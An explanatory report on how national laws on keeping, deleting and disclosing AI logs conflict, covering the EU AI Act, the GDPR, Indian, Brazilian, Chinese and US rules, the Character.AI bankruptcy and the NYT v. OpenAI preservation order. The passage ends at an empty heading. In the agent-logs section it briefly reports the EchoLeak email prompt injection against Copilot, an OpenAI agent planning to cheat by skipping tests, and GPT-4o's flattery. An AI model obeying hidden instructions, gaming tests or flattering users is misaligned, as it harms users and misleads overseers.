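# Conflicting national rules on keeping and disclosing AI logs

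## What AI logs contain and which states can regulate them

An AI log is a stored record of what people asked an AI system and what the system produced or did, along with the time, account and model version. Companies accumulate logs when they run models for other people. A few companies now do this for users around the world, and the states where those users live make their own rules about the logs. Some rules require companies to keep logs so that investigators can later work out why a system caused harm. Others require companies to delete them because months of chatbot conversations can reveal a great deal about a person. Courts and police forces demand copies, and some governments forbid companies to send them abroad.

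Two such rules can differ without conflicting. Whether they conflict depends on what the log contains, which company holds it, and which states have a claim to regulate that company.

### The records a hosted model leaves behind

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and users reach it over the internet. The most obvious records are the prompts users type or upload and the model's outputs. By default, OpenAI stores both for up to 30 days for most uses of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. The same logs can include data OpenAI derives from the text, such as the results of classifiers, which automatically check prompts and outputs for signs of misuse.

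AI companies also collect information about the user. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists names, contact and payment details, dates of birth, IP addresses, device identifiers, approximate location and the time of each request. Companies may also keep conclusions they draw about users from their chats, according to Abdalla's *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written after a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. A participant in that discussion pointed out that governments can obtain only what a company has collected and kept, and that their access depends largely on whether the company can link the information to a particular user.

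Safety systems create additional records. For consumer versions of its Claude models, Anthropic removes a conversation from storage within 30 days after the user deletes it, according to the company's *How long do you store my data?* If automated systems flag the conversation as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Human review adds the reviewer's notes and decision. For its most capable models, Anthropic also records each time a reviewer opens a stored conversation, in a log that reviewers cannot alter, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Flags and notes can matter a great deal in a legal dispute because they show what the company suspected and since when.

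An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or an email account, leaves much more data behind. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need after something went wrong, including the developer's standing instructions to the model, the user's prompts, the web pages and other material the agent read, the model's written reasoning, each action it took with a tool, and the timestamps and identifiers that link these records. The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories don't establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. A full activity log could help settle that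 question, although a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

Agent logs also include information about bystanders. An agent with access to an inbox may copy messages from people who have never used an AI system and live in a third country.

The model version in a log is needed to reproduce a failure. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and a record without a version number would not show whether a conversation came before or after the change. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep the exact version and settings, and a history of changes to them. Developers also have transcripts of internal tests. In one evaluation that the three researchers cite, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Such transcripts typically involve no customers, so privacy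 law is less of an obstacle to keeping them, but developers may have strong commercial reasons not to disclose them.

### Who holds the records

Someone who uses ChatGPT at home deals only with the provider, the company that supplies an AI model or system. At work there is usually also a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own business, and both may hold part of the log. When an employee uses Copilot, Microsoft generates an audit record with the user's identity, the time and references to the files that Copilot opened. Microsoft also captures the prompts and responses in the customer organisation's audit log.

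Many businesses rent models from a cloud host, a company that runs other developers' models on its own computers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does this through a service called Bedrock. Under the current version of AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps prompts to Claude Fable 5.2 and the model's outputs for up to 30 days and may review them. Anthropic, which developed the model, does not receive them. Under the version in force in June 2026, Amazon shared this material with Anthropic for the earlier Claude Fable 5. A demand to Anthropic for a Bedrock conversation might therefore have succeeded in June but would probably fail now. If the same customer had bought access directly from Anthropic, Anthropic would have held the log in both periods.

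Some large customers are about to hold the logs themselves. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, announced a scheme that lets businesses store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems still scan the data for misuse, and the warnings go to the customer. OpenAI had previewed a similar design that August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), in which it receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the underlying text. OpenAI still keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them.

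Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Prompts to those copies never reach the developer, so the developer has no log of them to keep, delete or hand over. The only records are those that the person running the model chose to make. A cloud host that runs the model could log the traffic but may decide not to. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, among the exceptions to AWS's 30-day storage of flagged traffic to OpenAI's models. A state that wants records of open-weight use has to find the operator, because the developer can offer only the transcripts of tests from before the release.

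### Five grounds for claiming authority

When a user in Munich asks a US company's chatbot a question, and the prompt and answer are stored on a server in Ireland, at least three states can claim authority over the log. Germany can base its claim on the user's location, the United States on the provider's nationality, and Ireland on the server's location.

Germany and the EU can base jurisdiction on the user's location. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there, even for free, or monitor their behavior there. It covers people in the EU regardless of citizenship or residence, including a tourist in Munich.

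The United States can base its jurisdiction on the company's seat, but a large provider may have more than one. For users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), OpenAI names a Dublin subsidiary as the controller, the company legally responsible for their personal data. When a company has an establishment like this in the EU, the GDPR covers the personal data it processes in the course of that establishment's activities, even if the processing happens elsewhere, such as on a server in Virginia.

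Ireland also has the server. Storage location matters most when officials want to go there to collect data. *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that criminal law is usually territorial, and its 2006 edition adds that investigators working inside another country need that country's consent or, preferably, its help. But storage location is an unreliable basis for jurisdiction over AI logs. OpenAI lets eligible business customers choose Europe as the storage region for prompts and outputs, but account data, metadata and usage statistics may be stored elsewhere, so the log of one Munich conversation can be in two places. On Bedrock, a customer can allow requests to move between regions, and AWS then stores the retained text in whichever region processed the request.

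A state can avoid these puzzles by basing its demands on control of the data. It orders a company within its jurisdiction to produce any data the company can retrieve, wherever that data is stored. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 takes this approach to demands by US authorities. This is one reason it matters who holds the encryption keys. A provider that can neither access nor decrypt a customer's log has a good argument that it does not control the log.

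The remaining ground is the place of harm. Suppose the Munich user uses the chatbot to defraud someone in Canada. Only the victim is in Canada; the user, the company and the server are all elsewhere. Competition law is a useful precedent. US antitrust law applies to conduct abroad that was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States, and the EU and China also apply their competition laws on the basis of effects, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*.

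These grounds have no agreed ranking. In 1987 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of US law, said that international law requires states to weigh their competing interests case by case. It dropped this view in 2018 because it found that state practice did not support it. A company may therefore be subject to several valid claims at once, and it has to look at what each state demands.

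### Four commands, and when they contradict each other

A state can order a company to keep a log, to delete it, to hand it over, or not to hand it over.

Some orders to keep records are retention duties, general rules that companies must store a type of record for at least a stated time. Others are preservation orders, which require one company to keep existing or future records that it would otherwise delete, but do not yet require it to hand them over. Most orders to delete follow from data minimisation, the rule that companies may collect and keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. A disclosure order is a binding demand to give records to a court, the police or a regulator. A blocking rule forbids a company to give records to a foreign authority, or to send them abroad, without domestic approval.

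A provider can follow many of these rules at the same time. It can keep the Munich log for Germany's purposes while obeying a blocking rule that forbids sending the log to anyone else. It can also give a court a copy on day 20 and delete the original on day 30. Contradictions arise mainly when one rule requires the provider to keep a log and another requires it to delete that log, or when one rule requires disclosure and another forbids it.

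US courts use the term "true conflict" for cases in which a party cannot obey both countries' laws. In *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court considered a claim by nineteen state attorneys general that London reinsurers had conspired to remove certain environmental insurance policies from the American market. The reinsurers replied that their coordination was lawful in Britain and asked for comity, the practice by which a court gives weight to another country's law and interests before enforcing its own. The Court refused by five votes to four. It found no true conflict because British law allowed the coordination but did not require it, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by not coordinating.

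By that standard, two laws truly conflict only if no single course of action satisfies both. The test is narrow, and the four dissenting judges would instead have weighed the two countries' interests, including Britain's heavy interest in regulating its own insurers. The test also leaves open what a court should do once it finds a true conflict. Some lower US courts then balance the two states' interests. Transnational Litigation Blog favors reading the decision as excusing a company only if foreign law compels the violation of US law, the company is likely to suffer severe sanctions for disobeying the foreign law, and it has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

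For retention periods the test reduces to arithmetic. Let *m* be the minimum number of days for which one law requires the provider to keep a record, and *M* the maximum after which another requires deletion. The provider can obey both by deleting on any day from *m* to *M*, and such a day exists whenever *m* is no greater than *M*. If more than two states are involved, *m* is the longest minimum and *M* the shortest maximum. Here is the Munich prompt under some invented rules:

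| US rule: keep for at least | EU rule: delete by | Can the provider obey both? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | day 90 | Yes, by deleting between day 30 and day 90 |
| 90 days | day 90 | Yes, but only by deleting on day 90 |
| 180 days | day 90 | No. From day 90 to day 180 it must break one of them |
| 180 days, for account data and model version only | day 90, for the prompt text only | Yes, by splitting the log |

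The second row resembles actual company policies. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days for the company's strongest models on every platform, while AWS keeps the same material for up to 30 days, so deletion on day 30 satisfies both. But a company policy cannot create a true conflict, because the company can change it. If a German rule required deletion after ten days, Anthropic could shorten its minimum or stop offering the model in Germany. It has already made a temporary exception for eligible business customers who need zero retention. AWS's software checks for such mismatches, and a customer who sets retention to zero and then calls a model that requires storage gets an error message instead of an answer.

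Real laws are harder to put in a table. They usually state a minimum as a number, such as the six months that the EU sets for the logs of certain high-risk AI systems, but often state a maximum as a standard, such as "no longer than necessary", which two lawyers may turn into quite different values of *M*. Exceptions can also remove a contradiction. If the EU rule in the third row did not apply while another legal duty required storage, the two rules would no longer conflict, provided that the exception covered duties under American law and not only European ones.

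The required retention periods can also change while the log exists. Suppose the provider is in the first row and plans to delete the Munich prompt on day 90. On day 80, a US court orders it to preserve the prompt until the end of a trial. The minimum retention period is now open-ended, so two laws that merely differed now conflict, unless the EU rule contains an exception. The provider learns of this only ten days before the planned deletion. If the order had arrived on day 100, the provider would already have deleted the prompt.

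When one state demands a log and another forbids its transfer, the provider can obey both only if the ban allows exceptions and the provider can get one in time. For example, suppose a US court orders a provider to hand over a prompt within 14 days, but another state's blocking rule permits the transfer only with the approval of a national authority, which takes 60 days to decide. Unless the court extends the deadline, the provider will have to break one law or the other on day 14. An extension to day 70 would let it obey both if the authority approves the transfer, but if the authority refuses, the conflict remains however long the extension.

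## Rules that require logs to be kept and rules that require deletion

The EU has laws of both types. Its 2024 AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of some AI systems for at least six months, and the GDPR requires them to delete personal data they no longer need. India, Brazil, China and the United States also have retention duties. Under the GDPR, a company can use a European retention duty to justify storing personal data, but it cannot use a foreign one in the same way.

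### The AI Act's six-month minimum

The AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems. Some of these are part of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The rest are listed in the Act's third annex and include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or identify people from their faces. Ordinary chatbot use is not listed, so the Act sets no minimum retention period for the Munich user's prompt. But a company can move a chatbot into the high-risk category by changing its purpose. If a recruitment agency turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, Article 25 makes the agency a provider, with a provider's duties.

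Under Article 12, the system must be designed to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The relevant events are those that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and those that the provider needs to monitor the product after release or the deployer needs to monitor its operation. The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version, requires those logs to show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that led to a match (inputs without a match need not be logged), and who verified the result.

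Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves what their logs should contain. A hiring tool could record only that version 3.2 gave applicant 4112 a score of 61 at 14:05, or it could also store the whole CV and the model's full answer. The fuller log would be far more useful to someone investigating discrimination but would contain far more personal data.

Under Article 19, providers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control, so if an employer stores the hiring tool's logs in its own cloud account and the provider has no access, the employer must keep them. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

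Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, much longer than the six months for logs. An investigator who arrives in the third year may be able to read how the hiring tool was meant to work, but not what it did to a particular applicant. The Act also requires some data to be deleted. If police use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect and the responsible authority refuses to approve the search, the police must delete the personal data linked to it.

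None of the logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national regulators were running late, so the EU published an amending law, the "digital omnibus" on AI, in July 2026. That law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the third annex and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. For AI in machinery, the European Commission must instead add comparable requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

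Older systems also get a grace period. A provider that lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the six-month rule for years. How often this happens will depend on what counts as a significant change. Many AI products replace their underlying model every few months, and a regulator could reasonably treat that as a significant change.

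### What the GDPR requires companies to delete

Besides data minimisation, Article 5 of the GDPR requires storage limitation, which means a company may not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than its purposes require. The article sets no time limit, so the company has to choose one and be able to justify it to a regulator. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk to users, but the log is still personal data for a company that holds the key linking codes to names.

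The purpose therefore determines how long a provider may keep logs. If a provider stores prompts for 30 days to detect misuse, and has no other use for them, it must delete them on day 30. It may keep a flagged conversation longer only if it has a reason that covers the extra time. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged text would be easier to defend for a user who has repeatedly tried to build malware than for a novelist whose violent scene triggered a classifier by mistake.

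Article 17 adds a right to erasure. People can require a company to delete their data if, for example, the company no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully, or if they have withdrawn the consent the processing relied on. The company normally has a month to respond. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A company also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR to store personal data. These include the user's consent, the performance of a contract, the company's legitimate interests, and compliance with a legal obligation. Article 6(3) limits the last of these to obligations under EU law or the law of a member state to which the company is subject. Article 17 makes a matching exception to the right to erasure when EU or member-state law requires the company to keep the data.

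The AI Act's six-month duty is EU law, so it meets that condition. Once the duty applies, a rejected applicant who asks for deletion in the second month will usually have to wait. But the AI Act's minimum applies "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, particularly data protection law. Each law thus contains an exception for the other, since the GDPR permits six months of storage if it is a legal obligation, and the AI Act no longer requires six months if the GDPR requires earlier deletion.

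One way to resolve this circularity is to identify which parts of the log the AI Act requires. The score, the time and the version number serve the monitoring purposes in Article 12, so the company should normally keep them for at least six months. If the full CV adds nothing to that monitoring, data minimisation requires the company to leave it out or delete it sooner. This seems the most workable reading, but no court has tested it, because the duty to keep logs is not yet in force.

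### Retention duties outside the EU

India has the broadest rule now in force. In April 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, directed service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies to keep logs of all their information and communication systems for a rolling 180 days. An official FAQ published the next month listed firewall, database and application logs as examples. An AI provider's application logs might contain prompts, but the directions do not mention prompts. The directions also require VPN companies, which hide users' internet addresses, to keep customers' names and contact details for at least five years. Several removed their servers from India in response.

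India's data protection rules of November 2025 require companies to keep personal data, the associated traffic data and logs of the processing for at least one year. An AI provider would find it hard to argue that this excludes prompts in which users describe themselves. The government gave companies 18 months from publication to prepare.

Brazil's internet law of 2014, the Marco Civil, is much narrower. Companies that run internet applications as a business must keep access records for six months. The law defines these as records of the date and time someone used an application from a particular IP address, which do not include what the person typed. The duty also applies to foreign companies that offer services to the Brazilian public.

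China requires some logs to be kept but also limits the collection and retention of personal information. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The generative-AI measures of 2023, which govern services offered to the public in mainland China, forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully retaining prompts that can identify a user. But if a provider discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activity, it must take action against the user, keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. Under rules on labelling AI content, in force since September 2025, a provider that supplies content without a visible label at a user's request must log who received it and keep that log for at least six months.

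The United States has no general federal duty to keep chatbot logs. But online providers that become aware of child sexual abuse material must, under federal law, report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, and then preserve the contents of the report for a year. Before 2024 the period was 90 days. The law does not require providers to search for the material.

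| Law | Records it covers | Minimum period | Does it cover what the user typed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Events in high-risk systems | Six months, subject to data protection law | Only if monitoring the system requires it |
| India, CERT-In directions | Logs of all information and communication systems | 180 days | Unclear |
| India, data protection rules of 2025 | Personal data, traffic data and processing logs | One year | Yes, where it is personal data |
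| Brazil, Marco Civil | Date, time and IP address of each use | Six months | No |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | Six months | Unclear |
| China, generative-AI measures | Records of illegal use | None stated | Probably |
| United States, child-abuse reports | Contents of the report | One year | Yes, if the provider reported it |

These laws differ more than their similar retention periods suggest. Six calendar months last at most 184 days, so a provider that deleted its routine logs on day 184 would satisfy the Brazilian law, the Chinese network rule and the CERT-In directions. But it would not always have to keep the conversations that long. Under the Brazilian law, it could delete the text of the conversations after 30 days and keep only the access records for the remaining five months. Deleting the text early would be riskier in India, where the one-year rule may prohibit it.

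The rules overlap even less because their territorial scope differs. A provider can apply the Indian retention period to Indian users and a shorter one to European users if it can tell them apart and stores their logs separately. Compliance is hardest when both sets of rules apply to the same log, for instance because a company processes a German customer's conversations at a support centre in India.

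### Why a foreign duty does not count by itself

Suppose the Munich user's conversation is in such a log, and Indian law requires the company to keep it for 180 days. The company cannot use its Indian obligation to justify this to a European regulator, because only obligations under EU or member-state law count under Article 6(3). The exception to the user's right to deletion in Article 17 has the same limit. Both limits also exclude obligations under American law.

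Storage may still be lawful if the company has another legal basis, most obviously its legitimate interests. The company would have to identify a real interest, show that it needs the log to pursue it, and show that the user's rights do not outweigh it. The user could then object on grounds specific to their situation.

The closest official guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) cover the disclosure of personal data to foreign courts and agencies that demand it. Under the guidelines, a foreign authority's request is not in itself a legal basis for processing, though an international agreement may provide one, according to the law firm Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*. Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Requests from Third Country Authorities*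 reported that under the December 2024 draft, legitimate interests could be a basis in exceptional cases, after a balancing test and only for objectively necessary data.

A foreign retention duty is harder to present as exceptional, since it affects every user every day, but storing a record intrudes less than giving it to a foreign police force. The company's best argument may be its own security needs. If its security team needs 180 days of access records to trace slow attacks, that need can justify the storage in Europe, and the company will also satisfy the Indian directions. It would be harder to find a security reason for keeping the full text of every conversation for a year.

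A true conflict therefore arises only if the foreign law requires a retention period or a type of record that no other European legal basis supports. An agreement between the EU and the foreign state, or a European law requiring the same storage, could remove that conflict.

Article 17 of the GDPR, which covers the right to erasure, makes an exception for data that a company needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The wording does not limit this exception to European courts, so a company can invoke it for logs relevant to an American lawsuit. The company may struggle to apply it to a broad order such as the one that required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations in 2025.

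### Limits on Europe's own retention laws

A European duty to keep logs can also fail to justify keeping them. Article 6(3) of the GDPR requires the law imposing the duty to pursue a public interest and be proportionate, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy and personal data. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has relied on the Charter to reject several laws that made communications companies keep records about everyone.

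*Digital Rights Ireland*, decided in 2014, concerned a 2006 directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep traffic and location data for between six months and two years. Such data show who contacted whom, when and from where. The Court accepted that the data can be valuable in criminal investigations, but struck down the directive. The directive covered practically the whole European population, including people with no connection to any crime, set no adequate limits on access by the authorities, and did not require companies to keep the data within the EU.

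Several governments kept national retention laws in place. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), which concerned Swedish and British legislation, the EU's Court of Justice held that member states may not require the general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. They may require targeted retention to fight serious crime, such as retention of data on particular groups of people or places, if they limit it to what is strictly necessary. Except in urgent cases, a court or independent body must approve access to the data beforehand.

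*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) relaxed the rule. A state facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable may order general retention for a limited time, subject to independent review. To fight serious crime, it may require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses for a limited period. In a second case of the same name, in 2024, the Court allowed general retention of IP addresses even to pursue lesser offences such as online copyright infringement, provided that companies store the addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can combine them to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life.

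The police have a serious argument for retention, and the Court partly accepted it in later rulings. Investigators often learn of an offence months after it happened, and they cannot order a company to preserve data that it has already deleted. If the Canadian fraud victim discovers the crime after four months and the chatbot provider deletes logs after 30 days, even a perfectly targeted order would produce nothing. The Court acknowledged in 2020 that an IP address may be the only lead for some online offences. Targeting by place, such as an airport or a high-crime district, also makes little sense for a chatbot that anyone can use from anywhere.

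The privacy argument is stronger for conversations than for IP addresses. In 2014 the Court found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it did not permit anyone to learn the content of communications. A duty to keep every chatbot conversation could not be defended on that ground, because the conversations are themselves content. The duty would cover millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything, including some who ask about an illness, a divorce or a crime they have suffered.

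Most of these rulings concern telephone and internet companies, and the legislation governing those companies may not cover chatbot providers. But in 2020 the Court held that the GDPR, read with the Charter, also forbids national laws that make hosting companies keep their users' personal data generally and indiscriminately. A law requiring providers to keep all chatbot logs for the police would probably be unlawful for the same reason. The AI Act's logging duty seems less open to this challenge because it covers a limited set of systems, is meant to detect their failures, and is subject to data protection law. Legislators who want a wider duty for investigating AI misuse could draw on the 2024 ruling and require providers to keep identifying records longer than conversations and store the two separately.

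### The cost of keeping logs

On 6 May 2026 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a joint investigation into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set retention periods for various types of personal information, but released the models before it had finalised a formal retention and deletion policy. It had no retention schedule for text collected from public websites, which it stored "as long as necessary to train successive iterations of OpenAI's models". Since a company can always plan another model, this set no real limit on how long OpenAI could keep the text.

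This finding concerns training data more than logs, but the two overlap because OpenAI used some ChatGPT conversations for training. Deleting a conversation's log doesn't undo its use in training. OpenAI told the regulators that removing specific information from a trained model is not currently feasible. If someone asks for deletion and OpenAI can verify that the information relates uniquely to that person, it blocks the information from ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of future training.

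OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but adopted formal retention schedules. It also wants to keep retired training datasets as a historical benchmark for "scientific integrity". For future datasets, it promised to give the regulators a report on the controls that prevent their reuse in active model development, and to reassess regularly whether it still needs each dataset. Although the federal and Quebec authorities had investigated OpenAI together, they reached different conclusions on retention. The federal commissioner regarded the issue as conditionally resolved based on OpenAI's commitments, while Quebec's authority found it unresolved and made its own recommendations.

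Stored conversations also have a market value, as the bankruptcy of Character.AI has shown. Its users talk to AI characters for weeks or months, and its operator, Character Technologies, keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 (KQED, *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*, 2026) and then proposed to auction the platform, including its users' chat histories.

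On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected in court to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The archive covers more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). It links the chats to profiles and IP addresses, and includes risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some people had discussed self-harm or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists. Character.AI had promised in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the attorneys general argued that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow that policy or honor users' deletion requests.

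The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, initially offered $10 million (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*) and won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million for the platform. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the information moves with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts and chat histories. The terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, which meets one of the coalition's demands. The bankruptcy court has not yet approved the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

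The attorneys general maintain that privacy laws still apply to a bankrupt company, and the court has ordered an independent ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), therefore overstated the position when describing bankruptcy as a way out of all privacy obligations, in comments quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. But the protections depend on officials intervening after the company has built up the archive. If Character.AI had deleted conversations after 30 days, it would have had about a month of them to transfer.

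Users of a role-playing service may want their histories kept, and no retention duty forced Character.AI to store them all. Deleting them would also have destroyed evidence of how the characters treated children. But a provider that keeps logs because the law requires it can also go bankrupt. Article 18 of the AI Act requires each member state to decide how technical documentation will remain available to the authorities if a provider fails, but Article 19 contains no such provision for logs.

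## Court orders that override deletion

A lawsuit can oblige a company to keep or hand over logs even where it has no other duty to keep them. US courts matter most here because several of the largest AI providers are American and US procedure gives each side broad access to the other's records before trial, through discovery. When a company objects that foreign law forbids it to comply, US judges apply a test from a Supreme Court case about a plane crash.

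### The *Aérospatiale* test

In August 1980 a French-made light aircraft crashed in Iowa, injuring the pilot and a passenger. Three people sued the two French state-owned companies that made it and asked for documents such as design specifications. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which a court in one country asks the authorities of another to collect evidence. They added that French criminal law prohibited them from answering in any other way.

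The French law, a blocking rule from 1980, forbids anyone to request, seek or disclose economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty or another law allows it. Anyone who receives such a request must inform the government. The magistrate who first heard the companies' objection noted that France had adopted the law to hinder American antitrust cases and did not seem to enforce it strictly.

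The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale et al. v. United States District Court* (1987) treats the treaty as optional. Four of the nine justices would have made it the usual starting point, but the majority thought requests under the treaty would often be slow, expensive and less likely to produce the evidence. It added that the French companies had chosen to sell aircraft in the United States, and that a special exemption from discovery would give them an advantage over American manufacturers.

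The Court left it to trial judges to decide, case by case, how much weight to give the other country's interests. It listed five factors that are relevant to any comity analysis:

- how important the information is to the lawsuit
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether the party could get it in another way
- how far a refusal would harm important US interests, or disclosure would harm those of the state where the information is located

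Suppose a newspaper asks for one conversation in which ChatGPT recited its article to a user in Munich. The request is specific, the conversation matters to the case, and the newspaper may have no other way to get it. A request for every German conversation from 2025 would be much weaker, because almost all of them would be unrelated to the newspaper and Germany's privacy interest would be much larger.

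US courts usually order production despite a foreign blocking rule. Such a rule does not remove a US court's power over a company within its jurisdiction, and under *Aérospatiale* it carries weight only to the extent that its terms and enforcement show a real interest in keeping specific kinds of material secret. The French law covers almost any business document, so it is weak evidence of such an interest. Convictions under it have also been very rare, although in 2007 France's highest criminal court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information for an American lawsuit. A judge who doubts that France will punish the company has little reason to excuse it from production.

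Foreign law can matter more when a judge decides how to punish a company for disobeying an order. In 1958 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a company to produce Swiss bank records. But it reversed the dismissal of the company's lawsuit for failing to produce them, because the company had tried in good faith to comply and Swiss law had prevented it.

The GDPR should carry more weight than the French law under this test, because it protects individuals instead of shielding companies from litigation, and regulators enforce it with large fines. But *Aérospatiale* concerns disclosure, and in the main dispute over AI logs, the judge at first ordered the company only to keep the logs.

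### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission to build their AI models, and other news organisations later brought similar claims. One issue is how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion, or where a contract or privacy law required it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Court Orders OpenAI to Retain All Output Log Data*.

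Judge Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). People who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might well delete the conversation afterwards, in which case the remaining chats would understate how often this happened.

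Lightcap (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and businesses that used the API without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. It also did not cover businesses with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and did not yet have to give any of it to the newspapers.

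OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy commitments and privacy law. On 16 May Judge Wang refused to reconsider. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, she thought it premature to rule on proportionality before the parties had supplied more information. Deferring that ruling also postponed any serious consideration of European law. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that at a hearing on 27 May she told OpenAI that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public.

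There is a good argument for preserving data first and deciding on proportionality later, because a company can delete any excess after a later ruling, but nobody can recover evidence that is already gone. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that hackers can steal even temporarily retained data and police can demand it. EFF also rejected the idea that people who delete their chats are probably hiding copyright infringement. Many more people presumably delete chats about their health, money or relationships.

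District Judge Sidney Stein, who is in charge of the case, was not persuaded. On 26 June he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their data because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He also suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. That answers the complaint that OpenAI was breaking its promises to users, but a company cannot use its terms of service to remove users' GDPR rights.

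### What European law allowed in the meantime

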